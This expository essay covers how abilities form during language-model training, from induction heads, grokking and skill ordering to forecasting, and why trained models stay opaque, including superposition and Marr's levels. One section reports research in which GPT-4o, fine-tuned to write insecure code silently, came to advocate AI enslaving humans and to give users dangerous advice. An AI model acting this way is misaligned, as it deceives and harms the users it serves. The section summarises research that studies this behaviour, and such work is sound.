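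The patching experiment is good evidence that attention patterns were limiting these models. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, and each main result concerns a single prompt. In the repetition task, the same model learned to complete different strings at different times. In the 410-million-weight models, the sets of 16 heads for two strings shared six heads on average, which is well above chance but less than half. So "repeating a string" was not one ability that the models gained all at once, and a test with many strings would probably show a more gradual rise.

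### Why some patterns are hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues also built a task with a single correct attention pattern, because ordinary text has none. The model reads 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on the bits at three input positions, which stay the same throughout training. It is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this rule a linear map.

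Suppose the first output bit depends on inputs 2, 5 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1. An even number of them are 1, so the output is 0. A model that uses only inputs 2 and 5 does no better than guessing, because input 11 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Finding two of the three inputs therefore doesn't lower the loss by itself, so gradient descent has little signal to follow until the model uses all three.

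The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on this task. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and each drop came when the model learned one of the output bits. At the drop they examined most closely, two heads had narrowed their attention to the relevant inputs. With other random seeds, models learned the output bits in a different order and at different times.

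The number of possible input sets gives a rough idea of the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. When each output depended on eight inputs, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct inputs, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps, so the arithmetic was easy once it had the right inputs.

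Longer texts also make the search harder. In another artificial task, each symbol depended on three neighbouring symbols in the previous row. With rows of 512 symbols, no model made progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was the same as for short rows. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a minimal task the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

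Having more heads helped in both of Baherwani's artificial tasks. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the pattern early. This could explain why the larger Pythia models learned earlier. But adding layers didn't always help, since transformers with eight or 12 layers failed on the linear map that a single layer could learn.

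The team notes that the Pythia models all have fewer than a billion weights and that the abilities are simple. The correct patterns in the artificial tasks also depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head must find its target by content.

### Grokking and modular addition

In these Pythia experiments, attention patterns and behaviour changed between the same two checkpoints. Behaviour can also change long after the internal mechanism has started to form. The best example is grokking, in which a network soon gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones for a long time, until its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises.

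Researchers usually study grokking with modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. They train a small network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and co-authors found that such a network computes the answer by representing each number as an angle and adding the angles.

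On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. The network doesn't hold the angles themselves but their cosines and sines, and it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

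For 7 and 8, the cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the angle is 90 degrees, which is 3 on the clock. To choose an answer, the network in effect scores each candidate c by cos(a + b − c). The correct answer, 3, scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

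Nanda's network used a clock with 113 numbers, where neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart and get almost the same score. The network separated them by using several clocks that turn at different speeds. Numbers that are close together on one clock are far apart on another, so only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. The network learned this from sums and their answers alone, without being given any trigonometry.

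Once the researchers knew which method the trained network used, they could measure how much of it was present at each checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues describe, the trigonometric method developed gradually while the network was getting its training sums right from memory and its accuracy on new sums was still near chance. Accuracy on new sums jumped when this general method became dominant and training removed the memorised answers.

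One explanation for the switch involves weight decay, a part of the training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. Memorising more sums requires larger weights overall, while the general method needs weights of about the same size however many sums there are. With enough training examples, the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Barez and colleagues attribute this account to Varma and co-authors. It also predicted that a network that had learned the general method would go back to memorising if researchers continued its training on far fewer sums, and experiments confirmed this.

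A score on new examples can therefore hide a long period of progress. But Nanda's team could build their measure only after decoding the finished network, so nobody could have used it as an advance warning. Grokking experiments also repeat a small set of examples many times, whereas a large language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to large-scale pretraining.

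Models trained to fill in missing words offer a closer parallel. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chen and co-authors in which attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before the model's scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing this attention structure delayed the improvement.

### The order in which abilities appear

The overall loss can fall smoothly even if abilities appear in jumps, because any one skill affects few of a model's predictions. The quantisation model of Michaud and co-authors (2023) treats learning as the acquisition of many separate skills, each useful for a different share of the text. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. Learning it in a single step would lower the average loss by only 0.0002. Thousands of such steps at different times add up to a smooth curve. Skills that matter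 for more tokens tend to come first.

The quantisation model usually treats skills as independent, but several skills may depend on the same underlying structure. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on an invented language with its own grammar and rules about which properties each thing can have, such as that a man can walk but a telephone can't. Performance on several narrower tasks began to improve suddenly once the model had learned the grammar and these rules.

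Lubana and colleagues explain the timing with percolation, a theory of how networks become connected. If you draw a line between a thing and a property whenever the training text mentions them together, the lines at first form many small, separate clusters. Past a critical number of lines, most of the clusters join into one large one. A model that has learned this structure can accept combinations it has never seen. The theory predicted how the point of improvement would shift when the researchers changed the structure of the data, though only for this artificial language.

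Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a common order in which real language models learn tasks. They tested ten models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion weights, at about 20 checkpoints within the first trillion tokens of training. Their 91 tasks included simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running", and composite ones, such as turning it into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned once a model got 80 per cent of the answers exactly right.

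Models learned the tasks in a similar order, even when they had different training data. The average rank correlation over the 45 pairs of models was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Models first learned to copy text and resolve simple references, then to change case, then to change word forms, and then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned a composite task no earlier than either of its two components. In 19 cases they learned it before one component, and in three they learned it before both.

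These results fit the idea of a natural curriculum, in which models build complex skills from simpler ones. But part of the pattern could come from the scoring. Suppose a model can change word forms with 85 per cent accuracy and capitalise words with 85 per cent accuracy. If the errors are independent, it will do both correctly about 72 per cent of the time. It could therefore pass the threshold on each component but fail on the combination, even if it has nothing more to learn about combining them.

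The similarity also depended on using a fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They argue that this second measure is misleading because a weak model can reach most of its best score while still being bad at the task. The objection is reasonable, but it means the study supports the claim that models reach useful accuracy in a shared order more strongly than the claim that their learning curves have the same shape.

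Abilities can form in a stable order even if their timing is random, as it was in Baherwani's experiments. Liu's study could show that copying comes before translation, but its checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, too far to show whether a model trained from one seed learned to copy a few billion tokens before a model trained from another.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks without using any of those tasks' scores from training. For each task, they averaged the model's activations while it was answering correctly, then predicted the task's curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The predictions accounted for between 68 and 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Because the method needs the model's correct answers to a task, it can reconstruct the history of an existing ability but can't predict one that hasn't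 appeared.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, claims to have predicted when individual training runs would learn to copy repeated sequences with induction heads, using the appearance of a previous-token head as the warning sign. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same design and data and only the seeds differing.

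The models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, and the two times had a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability equally well, but its median notice of 50 steps was too short to be of much use as a forecast. Howe used half of the models to set a prediction interval about 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within it in all 15 of the other models.

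He then kept the rule unchanged and applied it to new training runs. It was right for all ten models with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and for nine out of ten with a different artificial language. The original rule also gave no false alarms on models that could not acquire the ability, either because their data had no repetition or because they had only one layer. This is much stronger evidence than most claims of early warning have, because according to Barez and colleagues, researchers have nearly always found the warning sign after training and then looked for it in old checkpoints.

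Further tests by Howe show how narrow the rule is. In one, he designed a language in which a previous-token head is useful for another purpose, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten models that could not learn to copy. He fixed this in both kinds of language by also requiring a slight improvement in copying before raising the alarm.

In the other test, he halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the gap between warning and ability more than doubled. He therefore replaced the fixed delay with a ratio. The ability arrives at about 1.19 times the step number of the warning, with a range from 1.11 to 1.36. This rule worked for all five new models. But for a warning at step 5,000, it gives a range from step 5,550 to step 6,800, a span of 1,250 steps, when the 30 original models differed by only 1,750 steps in total. The ratio still works after a change in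 training, but it is much less informative than the fixed delay about an individual seed.

The warning sign, a previous-token head, is half of the mechanism it predicts. An induction head needs one to work, so finding one is a useful clue that an induction head may form next. Howe could use this because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out how induction heads operate. For most abilities that developers might want to forecast, such as finding security flaws in software, nobody knows what the corresponding part would be. Howe's experiments show that the timing of one well-understood ability is predictable in very small models, which is less than his title suggests.

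Howe says he has not established that the method works for frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Small models are useful because researchers can train dozens of them, block an ability in some, and check what causes it in the others. The developer of a frontier model has only one run, and so has no comparison models in which the ability is blocked. Some findings may carry over, since Olsson's group saw induction heads form at about the same point in training across a wide range of model sizes. But a mechanism that accounts for nearly all of an ability in a two-layer model may be one of many contributors in a large one, and experiments on copying strings can't show how a model learns to carry out a long programming project.

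### Narrow training with broad effects

Post-training can also produce behaviour that nobody planned, and some of the evidence for this comes from large models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the problem.

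The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But in conversations unrelated to programming, it also sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave users dangerous advice. On questions selected by the researchers, about 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave none. "Emergent" here means "unprogrammed", the word's widest sense.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the original examples fit an assistant who is willing to harm the user, and that training strengthened this general tendency along with the habit of writing insecure code.

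Research on activations gives this explanation some support. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Wang and co-authors in which features associated with particular character types predicted whether a model would become misaligned after further training. They also describe another group's work on "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Changes in a model's character during post-training correlated strongly with movement along these directions. The researchers could also flag data likely to produce an unwanted trait by checking training examples against the directions beforehand. This check is possible before post-training because the pretrained model already represents the trait. It would not be possible at the start of pretraining, when the model's weights are random.

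## Why the models remain black boxes

People usually call a system a black box when they can see only its inputs and outputs. A language model with public weights is an unusual black box, because people can see all of its weights without understanding what they compute. Researchers who took apart a network for modular addition could print all of its weights from the start, but they still had to discover that the weights turned numbers into angles.

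### Steps nobody can follow and methods nobody knows

Most philosophical work on this problem starts from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the parts that matter for knowing whether and why the result is right. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, because of the kind of being a person is. A student may later understand a proof that was opaque at first, but a large simulation stays opaque to everyone because it has more steps than any group of people could check.

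Language models look hopelessly opaque by this standard. GPT-3 performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 350 billion in total. A person doing one operation per second would need about 11,000 years to work through the computation for a single token.

But much depends on which elements are relevant. Humphreys notes that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, discuss a case where the number of steps matters less than one might expect. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. The computer took more than a month to work through 1,834 basic cases, and no mathematician can check all of its work by hand. Still, Appel and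 Haken knew what the program was doing at every moment, because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster.

Duede and Davey compare this program with an imaginary neural network that has learned from examples to tell colourable maps from uncolourable ones. A mathematician could say which map the network was processing but not how it was judging the map, even if it had never made a mistake in tests. A language model takes too many steps to follow, as the 1977 program does, and its method is unknown, as the network's is. The unknown method is the more serious problem, because someone who knew it could ignore most of the steps.

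### Three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel divides knowledge of a program into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used.

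Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides a system's learning from the algorithm the system learns. A language model's developers know the first, which is gradient descent, but not the second. When a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", it might have identified the grammatical subject, matched the verb to the first noun, or combined several rules of thumb that usually give the same answer. The same training software could produce a model that uses any of these methods.

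Even programs that people wrote line by line can lack structural transparency. Creel describes how cosmologists ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors that their colleagues had overlooked. Whether a language model is structurally transparent depends on what counts as its code. A competent programmer can read the program that multiplies the matrices and see which lines compute attention. But if the weights also count as code, the model is structurally opaque, as Duede and Davey conclude, because nobody has identified the method the weights carry out, so nobody can explain how they do it.

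Creel illustrates run transparency with a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory and corrupt the data. Such an error leaves no trace in the algorithm or the code. Reconstructing a run of a language model requires the exact weights, the full prompt (including any instructions the company adds to the user's text) and the random draws that selected the tokens. A researcher who runs an open model can record all of these, together with every activation. The computer scientist David Bau told Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that neuroscientists may spend five years looking at a handful of neurons, while he can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes but has difficulty making sense of them.

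An open language model therefore has almost complete run transparency but very little functional transparency. Creel argues that one kind of transparency need not bring another, and she rejects the idea that tracing a program from input to output is enough to understand it. Some paths through a program, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, are easy to trace but reveal little about the other paths. Similarly, a researcher can't use a complete record of the activations for one prompt to predict what the model will do with the next one.

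### What disclosure would end

Creel's analysis deliberately leaves out secrecy, which is the first obstacle to studying a commercial model from outside. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reports that Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016: corporate or state secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and complexity of the method.

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque because the company that owns it keeps it secret. Doboszewski and Elder cite Cynthia Rudin, who observed that, judging by its documentation, the program isn't too complicated to understand. If the company published it, a statistician could explain it to the court. The judge might still not follow the formula, but teaching or expert advice can remedy that lack of expertise.

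Companies may withhold a language model's weights, training text and post-training details. Without the weights, outsiders can't record or change the model's activations. They also need the training text to check for contamination (test questions appearing in the training data), and without it they can't rule out that the model memorized a correct answer. A company may also replace the model behind a service, which prevents outsiders from repeating earlier experiments.

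Public weights remove only some of these obstacles. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 but not its training text. The developers of Pythia, a family of small models, published the weights, the checkpoints and the training text. Even so, when Baherwani and colleagues studied attention patterns in Pythia, they had to copy the patterns from one checkpoint to another, head by head, to find out what had changed when an ability appeared.

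Employees of the companies have full access to their own models but face the same difficulty. Havlík quotes researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, who wrote in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it led to the behaviour they saw. Disclosure would let more people work on that problem and make their results easier to check, but it wouldn't solve it. Burrell attributed this remaining opacity to a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of quantities and the scale at which people reason.

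### Why full access is not enough

The number of weights is an obvious cause of the mismatch, but a large formula can still be easy to interpret. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) gives linear regression as an example of a transparent model. Suppose a formula predicts an exam score as 40 + 5 × hours of study + 2 × hours of sleep. Each extra hour of study adds five points to the predicted score, however long the student sleeps. A formula with a thousand such terms would be tedious to read, but a reader could still interpret the terms one at a time.

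In a nonlinear function, the contribution of one input can depend on the values of the others. Consider a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x and y are each 0 or 1. If y is 0, changing x from 0 to 1 has no effect on the output, but if y is 1, the same change raises the output from 0 to 1. In a language model, y would itself be the output of other nonlinear units, and the result would feed into dozens of further layers. The effect of a weight therefore depends on the prompt and on many other weights.

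Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reports that Humphreys, in later work, called the representations in deep networks implicit and distributed. A representation is implicit if one has to make inferences or transform the numbers to find out what it refers to, and distributed if its information is spread over many units, with no single unit holding it.

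For example, suppose a model spreads two features across the same two numbers, representing "plural" by the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "past tense" by (0.71, −0.71). The first number is 0.71 for both a plural noun and a past-tense verb, so a researcher can't tell them apart from that number alone. But the two directions are perpendicular, so a researcher who knows them can change coordinates and recover both features exactly. She multiplies the stored vector entry by entry with each direction and adds up the products.

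Superposition makes the problem worse, because a network in superposition stores more features than its vectors have entries. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so a third feature has to overlap with them. The best arrangement for three equally important features puts their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A stands for French text, B for computer code and C for chess. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the stored vector by that feature's direction, as before. The product of any two of these directions is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, so each feature interferes with the readings of the other two.

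| Features present | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the interference, and the readings become 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are both present, each appears at half its strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the network can't tell this case from plain English prose with no code or chess.

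This arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in one passage out of 100, independently of the others, about 297 passages in 10,000 contain at least one of the features, but only about three contain more than one. The network gains a third feature and makes an error in about 1 per cent of the passages that contain any of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and co-authors trained small artificial networks and found that they stored extra features this way when the features were rare enough.

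The vectors of a large model have much more room. In Llama 3 70B, each vector has 8,192 entries, so up to 8,192 directions can all be perpendicular to one another. But two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the plane, so the model can hold far more than 8,192 features with little interference, as long as only a few are present at once. A researcher who inspects the model finds no number that stands for French and no list of the directions in use, and doesn't know how many directions to look for. Some researchers try to find them by training networks called sparse autoencoders. They don't yet know how much of a language model's computation fits this picture of separate features with fixed directions.

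### Does emergence explain the opacity?

Nobody programmed a language model's abilities, which explains why nobody had an account of them in advance, but not why such an account is so hard to find afterwards. People often explain the models' opacity by calling these abilities "emergent", but this is a weak explanation if the word only means "unprogrammed". Nobody designed the human heart, yet physiologists understand well how it pumps blood. People did write the code for climate models, but Creel describes how modellers add local fixes, called kludges, that make the program run without any theoretical reason. After enough of these fixes, the developers may no longer know what algorithm the program follows.

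Havlík makes a stronger argument, that we cannot analytically derive the behaviour of a whole network from the behaviour of each neuron, or work back from the abilities of the whole to the activity of the neurons. He also claims that we cannot derive from the training text which abilities a model will acquire, or identify the set of texts that produced a given ability.

To support this, Havlík compares neural networks with cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find the state after a thousand steps is to run all thousand. The philosopher Mark Bedau called this "underivability except by simulation" and treated it as a weak form of emergence. Havlík suggests that something similar may hold for neural networks, so that we can learn which abilities a network will develop only by training it.

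This is plausible for large models today, and the sensitivity of training to tiny changes in the starting weights supports it. But an analogy doesn't prove that no derivation exists. The argument also conflates predicting what training will produce with explaining the model it has produced. Meteorologists can't predict a particular storm a month ahead, but they can explain a good deal about it once it has formed. Similarly, Nanda and co-authors explained how a trained network did modular addition, even though nobody had derived the trigonometric method beforehand. Their network was tiny and did only one task, but the result shows that unprogrammed behaviour can sometimes be explained.

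Havlík compares neural networks with gases. Physicists established laws relating pressure, volume and temperature before they could derive them from the motion of molecules, and Havlík doubts that the derivation is complete even now. If it is incomplete, physicists have understood gases quite well without it, and the lack of such a derivation for neural networks would not rule out a similar understanding of them.

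Krakauer and colleagues make this kind of understanding central to emergence. They reserve the word for systems with a simpler description that still predicts what the whole system will do. They list five conditions and say the term typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | What happens in the system |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description |
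| Criticality | A rapid or abrupt change, like a phase transition, produces an organisation that can be described in a new way |
| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently |
| Novel bases | The system finds a new set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities |
| Generalisation | Abilities formed on one task also solve different tasks |

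A jump in a test score is therefore poor evidence of emergence. One model might add numbers by a general method of carrying digits, while another combines thousands of partial rules that each work for some sums. Both could improve abruptly and score 95 per cent, but only the first has a short description that covers nearly everything it does. To tell them apart, researchers have to study the models' internal workings, or at least test them on sums where the two methods give different answers.

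Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two types of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour comes from many simple parts that follow simple rules, as when water molecules form a whirlpool. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes its complexity from a complex environment, as brains and economies do. Language models are of the second type, because training adjusts each weight separately to fit an enormous amount of human writing. Their system-wide order doesn't simply follow from simple rules, and may just reproduce order in the text. A claim of emergence therefore has to identify both the property of the whole system and the local mechanism that produces it.

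Few claims about language models meet this requirement. Krakauer and colleagues consider sudden improvements, abilities that nobody trained for, and internal models of the world, and find the evidence suggestive but incomplete in all three cases. One of their better candidates is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, and a board position would be a much simpler description than millions of weights. But they cite another study that found something closer to a large "bag of heuristics", and they think the evidence that the model uses the representation to choose moves is weak.

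If Krakauer and colleagues are right about what emergence is, emergence should make a model easier to understand. Suppose a language model had a single internal variable for whether the subject is singular or plural, and used it in every kind of sentence. A researcher could then predict the verb's form from that variable and ignore billions of weights. Krakauer and colleagues describe everyday psychology as an effective theory of this sort, since people predict one another's actions from beliefs and desires without knowing anything about neurons.

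The simpler description only helps after someone has found it. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that recorded the motion of every molecule in a glass of water. The record would be complete, but nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts. A language model could likewise be emergent in Krakauer's sense and still opaque, because researchers lack the right concepts for describing it. It could also be opaque because no simple description exists, and we can't tell which from its opacity alone.

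### A limit of principle or of present tools

Whether a person could ever understand a language model depends on what an explanation must include. If it must include every arithmetic operation, the model is opaque in principle, because no tool will let a person follow 350 billion operations per token. By that standard a video game is opaque too, although its programmers can explain why a character jumps. A more useful standard counts only the elements needed to explain a behaviour. A person could then understand the model if the shortest adequate explanation were short enough to follow, and researchers have to find out by experiment how long it is.

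The evidence so far is mixed on whether models' mechanisms have compact explanations. Induction heads and modular addition have explanations that fit on a page, but Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Some behaviours may have compact explanations while others depend on thousands of small contributions that nobody could summarise without losing accuracy. Most of the opacity of today's models could still be due to a lack of tools and concepts, but there is no guarantee that better ones will remove it.

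Creel points out that for some programs there may be no way to predict the output without completing the computation. This hardly matters for a single prompt to a language model, because each prediction takes a fixed number of steps that a computer finishes quickly. But no developer can run every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ different prompts of just ten tokens. Predicting how a model will behave in general therefore requires a description that covers prompts nobody has tried. Researchers look for such descriptions in circuits, the sets of components that carry out part of a computation. They also read the chain of thought, though Bau warns that it shows only part of what the network does.

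### When opacity matters

Duede argues that philosophers exaggerate the damage opacity does to science, because scientists often use a network only to get an idea. His main example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic property called its signature, but they had no precise conjecture. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then measured how strongly each geometric property affected the network's error, and used the three that mattered most to formulate a conjecture.

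The network's accuracy gave the researchers a reason to look for a theorem, but the proof didn't rely on it, so a valid proof would hold even if they had completely misunderstood the network. Duede describes this as using the network in the context of discovery. In the context of justification, someone treats the output as the finding, as when a doctor acts on a network's diagnosis. Duede argues that opacity is a real obstacle in this second context because nobody can examine the reasons behind the output.

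A transparent program can sometimes justify a language model's output. Duede and Davey argue that mathematicians can know a result from a model's proof, even one too long for them to read, if the proof is written in a suitable form and a proof-checker that works by known rules accepts every step. But there is no such checker for a diagnosis or most legal advice.

Doboszewski and Elder defend a more general kind of trust, arguing that astronomers can rely on opaque methods for imaging black holes if other methods provide independent checks on the results. People come to trust many instruments they don't understand in this way. But the checks must cover the conditions in which people will use the method. Ratti gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancerous and healthy ones by using non-medical information that happens to be in them. Such a network can be highly accurate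 on images from the same source and fail on those from another hospital.

A good record of correct answers is also not enough in cognitive science, because researchers want to know how the model produces them. A model that always continues "The keys to the cabinet" with a plural verb might be matching the verb to the subject or to the first noun. The two rules predict different verbs after "Behind the keys, the cabinet", where the first noun is plural but the subject is singular, so a researcher can test which rule the model follows without seeing its weights.

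## Predicting behaviour from the training task

Before researchers can choose test sentences that separate two rules, they need some idea of which rules a model might be using. One way to find candidates is to start from the task developers trained the model to do.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr set out three levels of analysis in 1982, and one of his examples was a cash register. The computational level describes what problem the machine solves. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier scans the items in, and addition has this property, so the problem is arithmetic. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might, for example, add decimal or binary digits column by column. The implementation level describes which parts carry out the steps, such as gears in an old register and transistors in a new one.

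The table shows which methods Ku and colleagues place at each level.

| Level | Question | Methods for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Derive behaviour from the training objective; compare answers with the rules of probability or logic |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | Study systematic errors, similarity judgements and associations |
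| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Find circuits; change activations and observe the effect |

The implementation level of a language model consists of its units and weights rather than the chip, since the same model can run on many kinds of chip. Work at the computational level can be done without the weights, using only the training objective and the model's answers.

The main method at this level is rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990. The researcher describes a system's goal, environment and computational limits, and works out how a system well adapted to that problem would behave. The researcher then tests whether the real system behaves that way. Biologists reason similarly. Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds a year and retrieve them months later, so they should have good spatial memory. As McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023)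 recount in *Embers of Autoregression*, these birds do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on hidden food.

For a language model, the goal is to predict the next token, the environment is internet text, and the limits are the transformer's. But people use these models for other tasks, and a system may keep traces of its original purpose. For example, biologists attribute some human back pain to a spine that evolved in four-legged animals. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) looks for similar traces in language models. "Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it.

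### Why likely answers should be easier

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq". Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common the decoded sentence is. McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict that it would matter anyway:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

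The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(prompt | answer), called the likelihood, measures how well the prompt fits an answer. P(answer), called the prior, is the probability of that answer as a piece of text, regardless of the prompt. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the likelihood would be zero for every wrong answer and the prior would have no effect. But a trained network's estimates are rarely that exact, and when several answers have a likelihood above zero, the prior helps determine which is most probable.

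For example, when GPT-4 decoded a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", it replaced "chanted" with "changed". The codes for the two words differ by one letter. Suppose the model assigns "chanted" nine times the probability of "changed" based on the coded word alone, but "changed" is 50 times as probable in that sentence. The odds are then 50 to 9 in favour of "changed", a probability of about 85 per cent. If the model were better at decoding the cipher and the first ratio were 1,000 instead of nine, the probability of "changed" would fall to about 5 per cent.

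The same reasoning gives two further predictions. Models should do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, because they have seen fewer examples and their likelihoods are less accurate. Rare inputs should also cause errors, but only when the model needs experience with those inputs. All these predictions are about which tasks are harder for models, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly don't claim that models are incapable of any of these tasks.

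### What GPT-4 got right and wrong

To test the prediction about answers, the researchers made three sets of 100 sentences. The first set contained likely sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", taken from a news site. For the second, they replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled most of the words in each sentence of the second set. They used the sentences as correct answers in several tasks. To test the prediction about tasks, they compared pairs of similar tasks that differ in how often they appear on the internet.

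The table shows the accuracy of a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The counting figures come from Ku and colleagues, and the others come from McCoy and colleagues.

| Task | Likely answer or common task | Unlikely answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Shuffled words: 53% |
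| Count the letters in a list | 30 letters: 97% | 29 letters: 17% |
| Join one letter from each word | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

The common formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no special use.

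Sorting lets us check whether reverse order is simply harder. In a large collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, "ascending" and "descending" are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 per cent of the time in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, so reversing the order can't be what made the task hard.

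Task difficulty explains the cipher results even less well. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of one and 76 per cent with a shift of three, but only 2 per cent with a shift of two. Shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common in web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent on all the others. With a shift of ten, it sometimes produced famous quotations unrelated to the coded message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule predicts such errors too, because the prior determines the answer when the likelihood carries almost no information.

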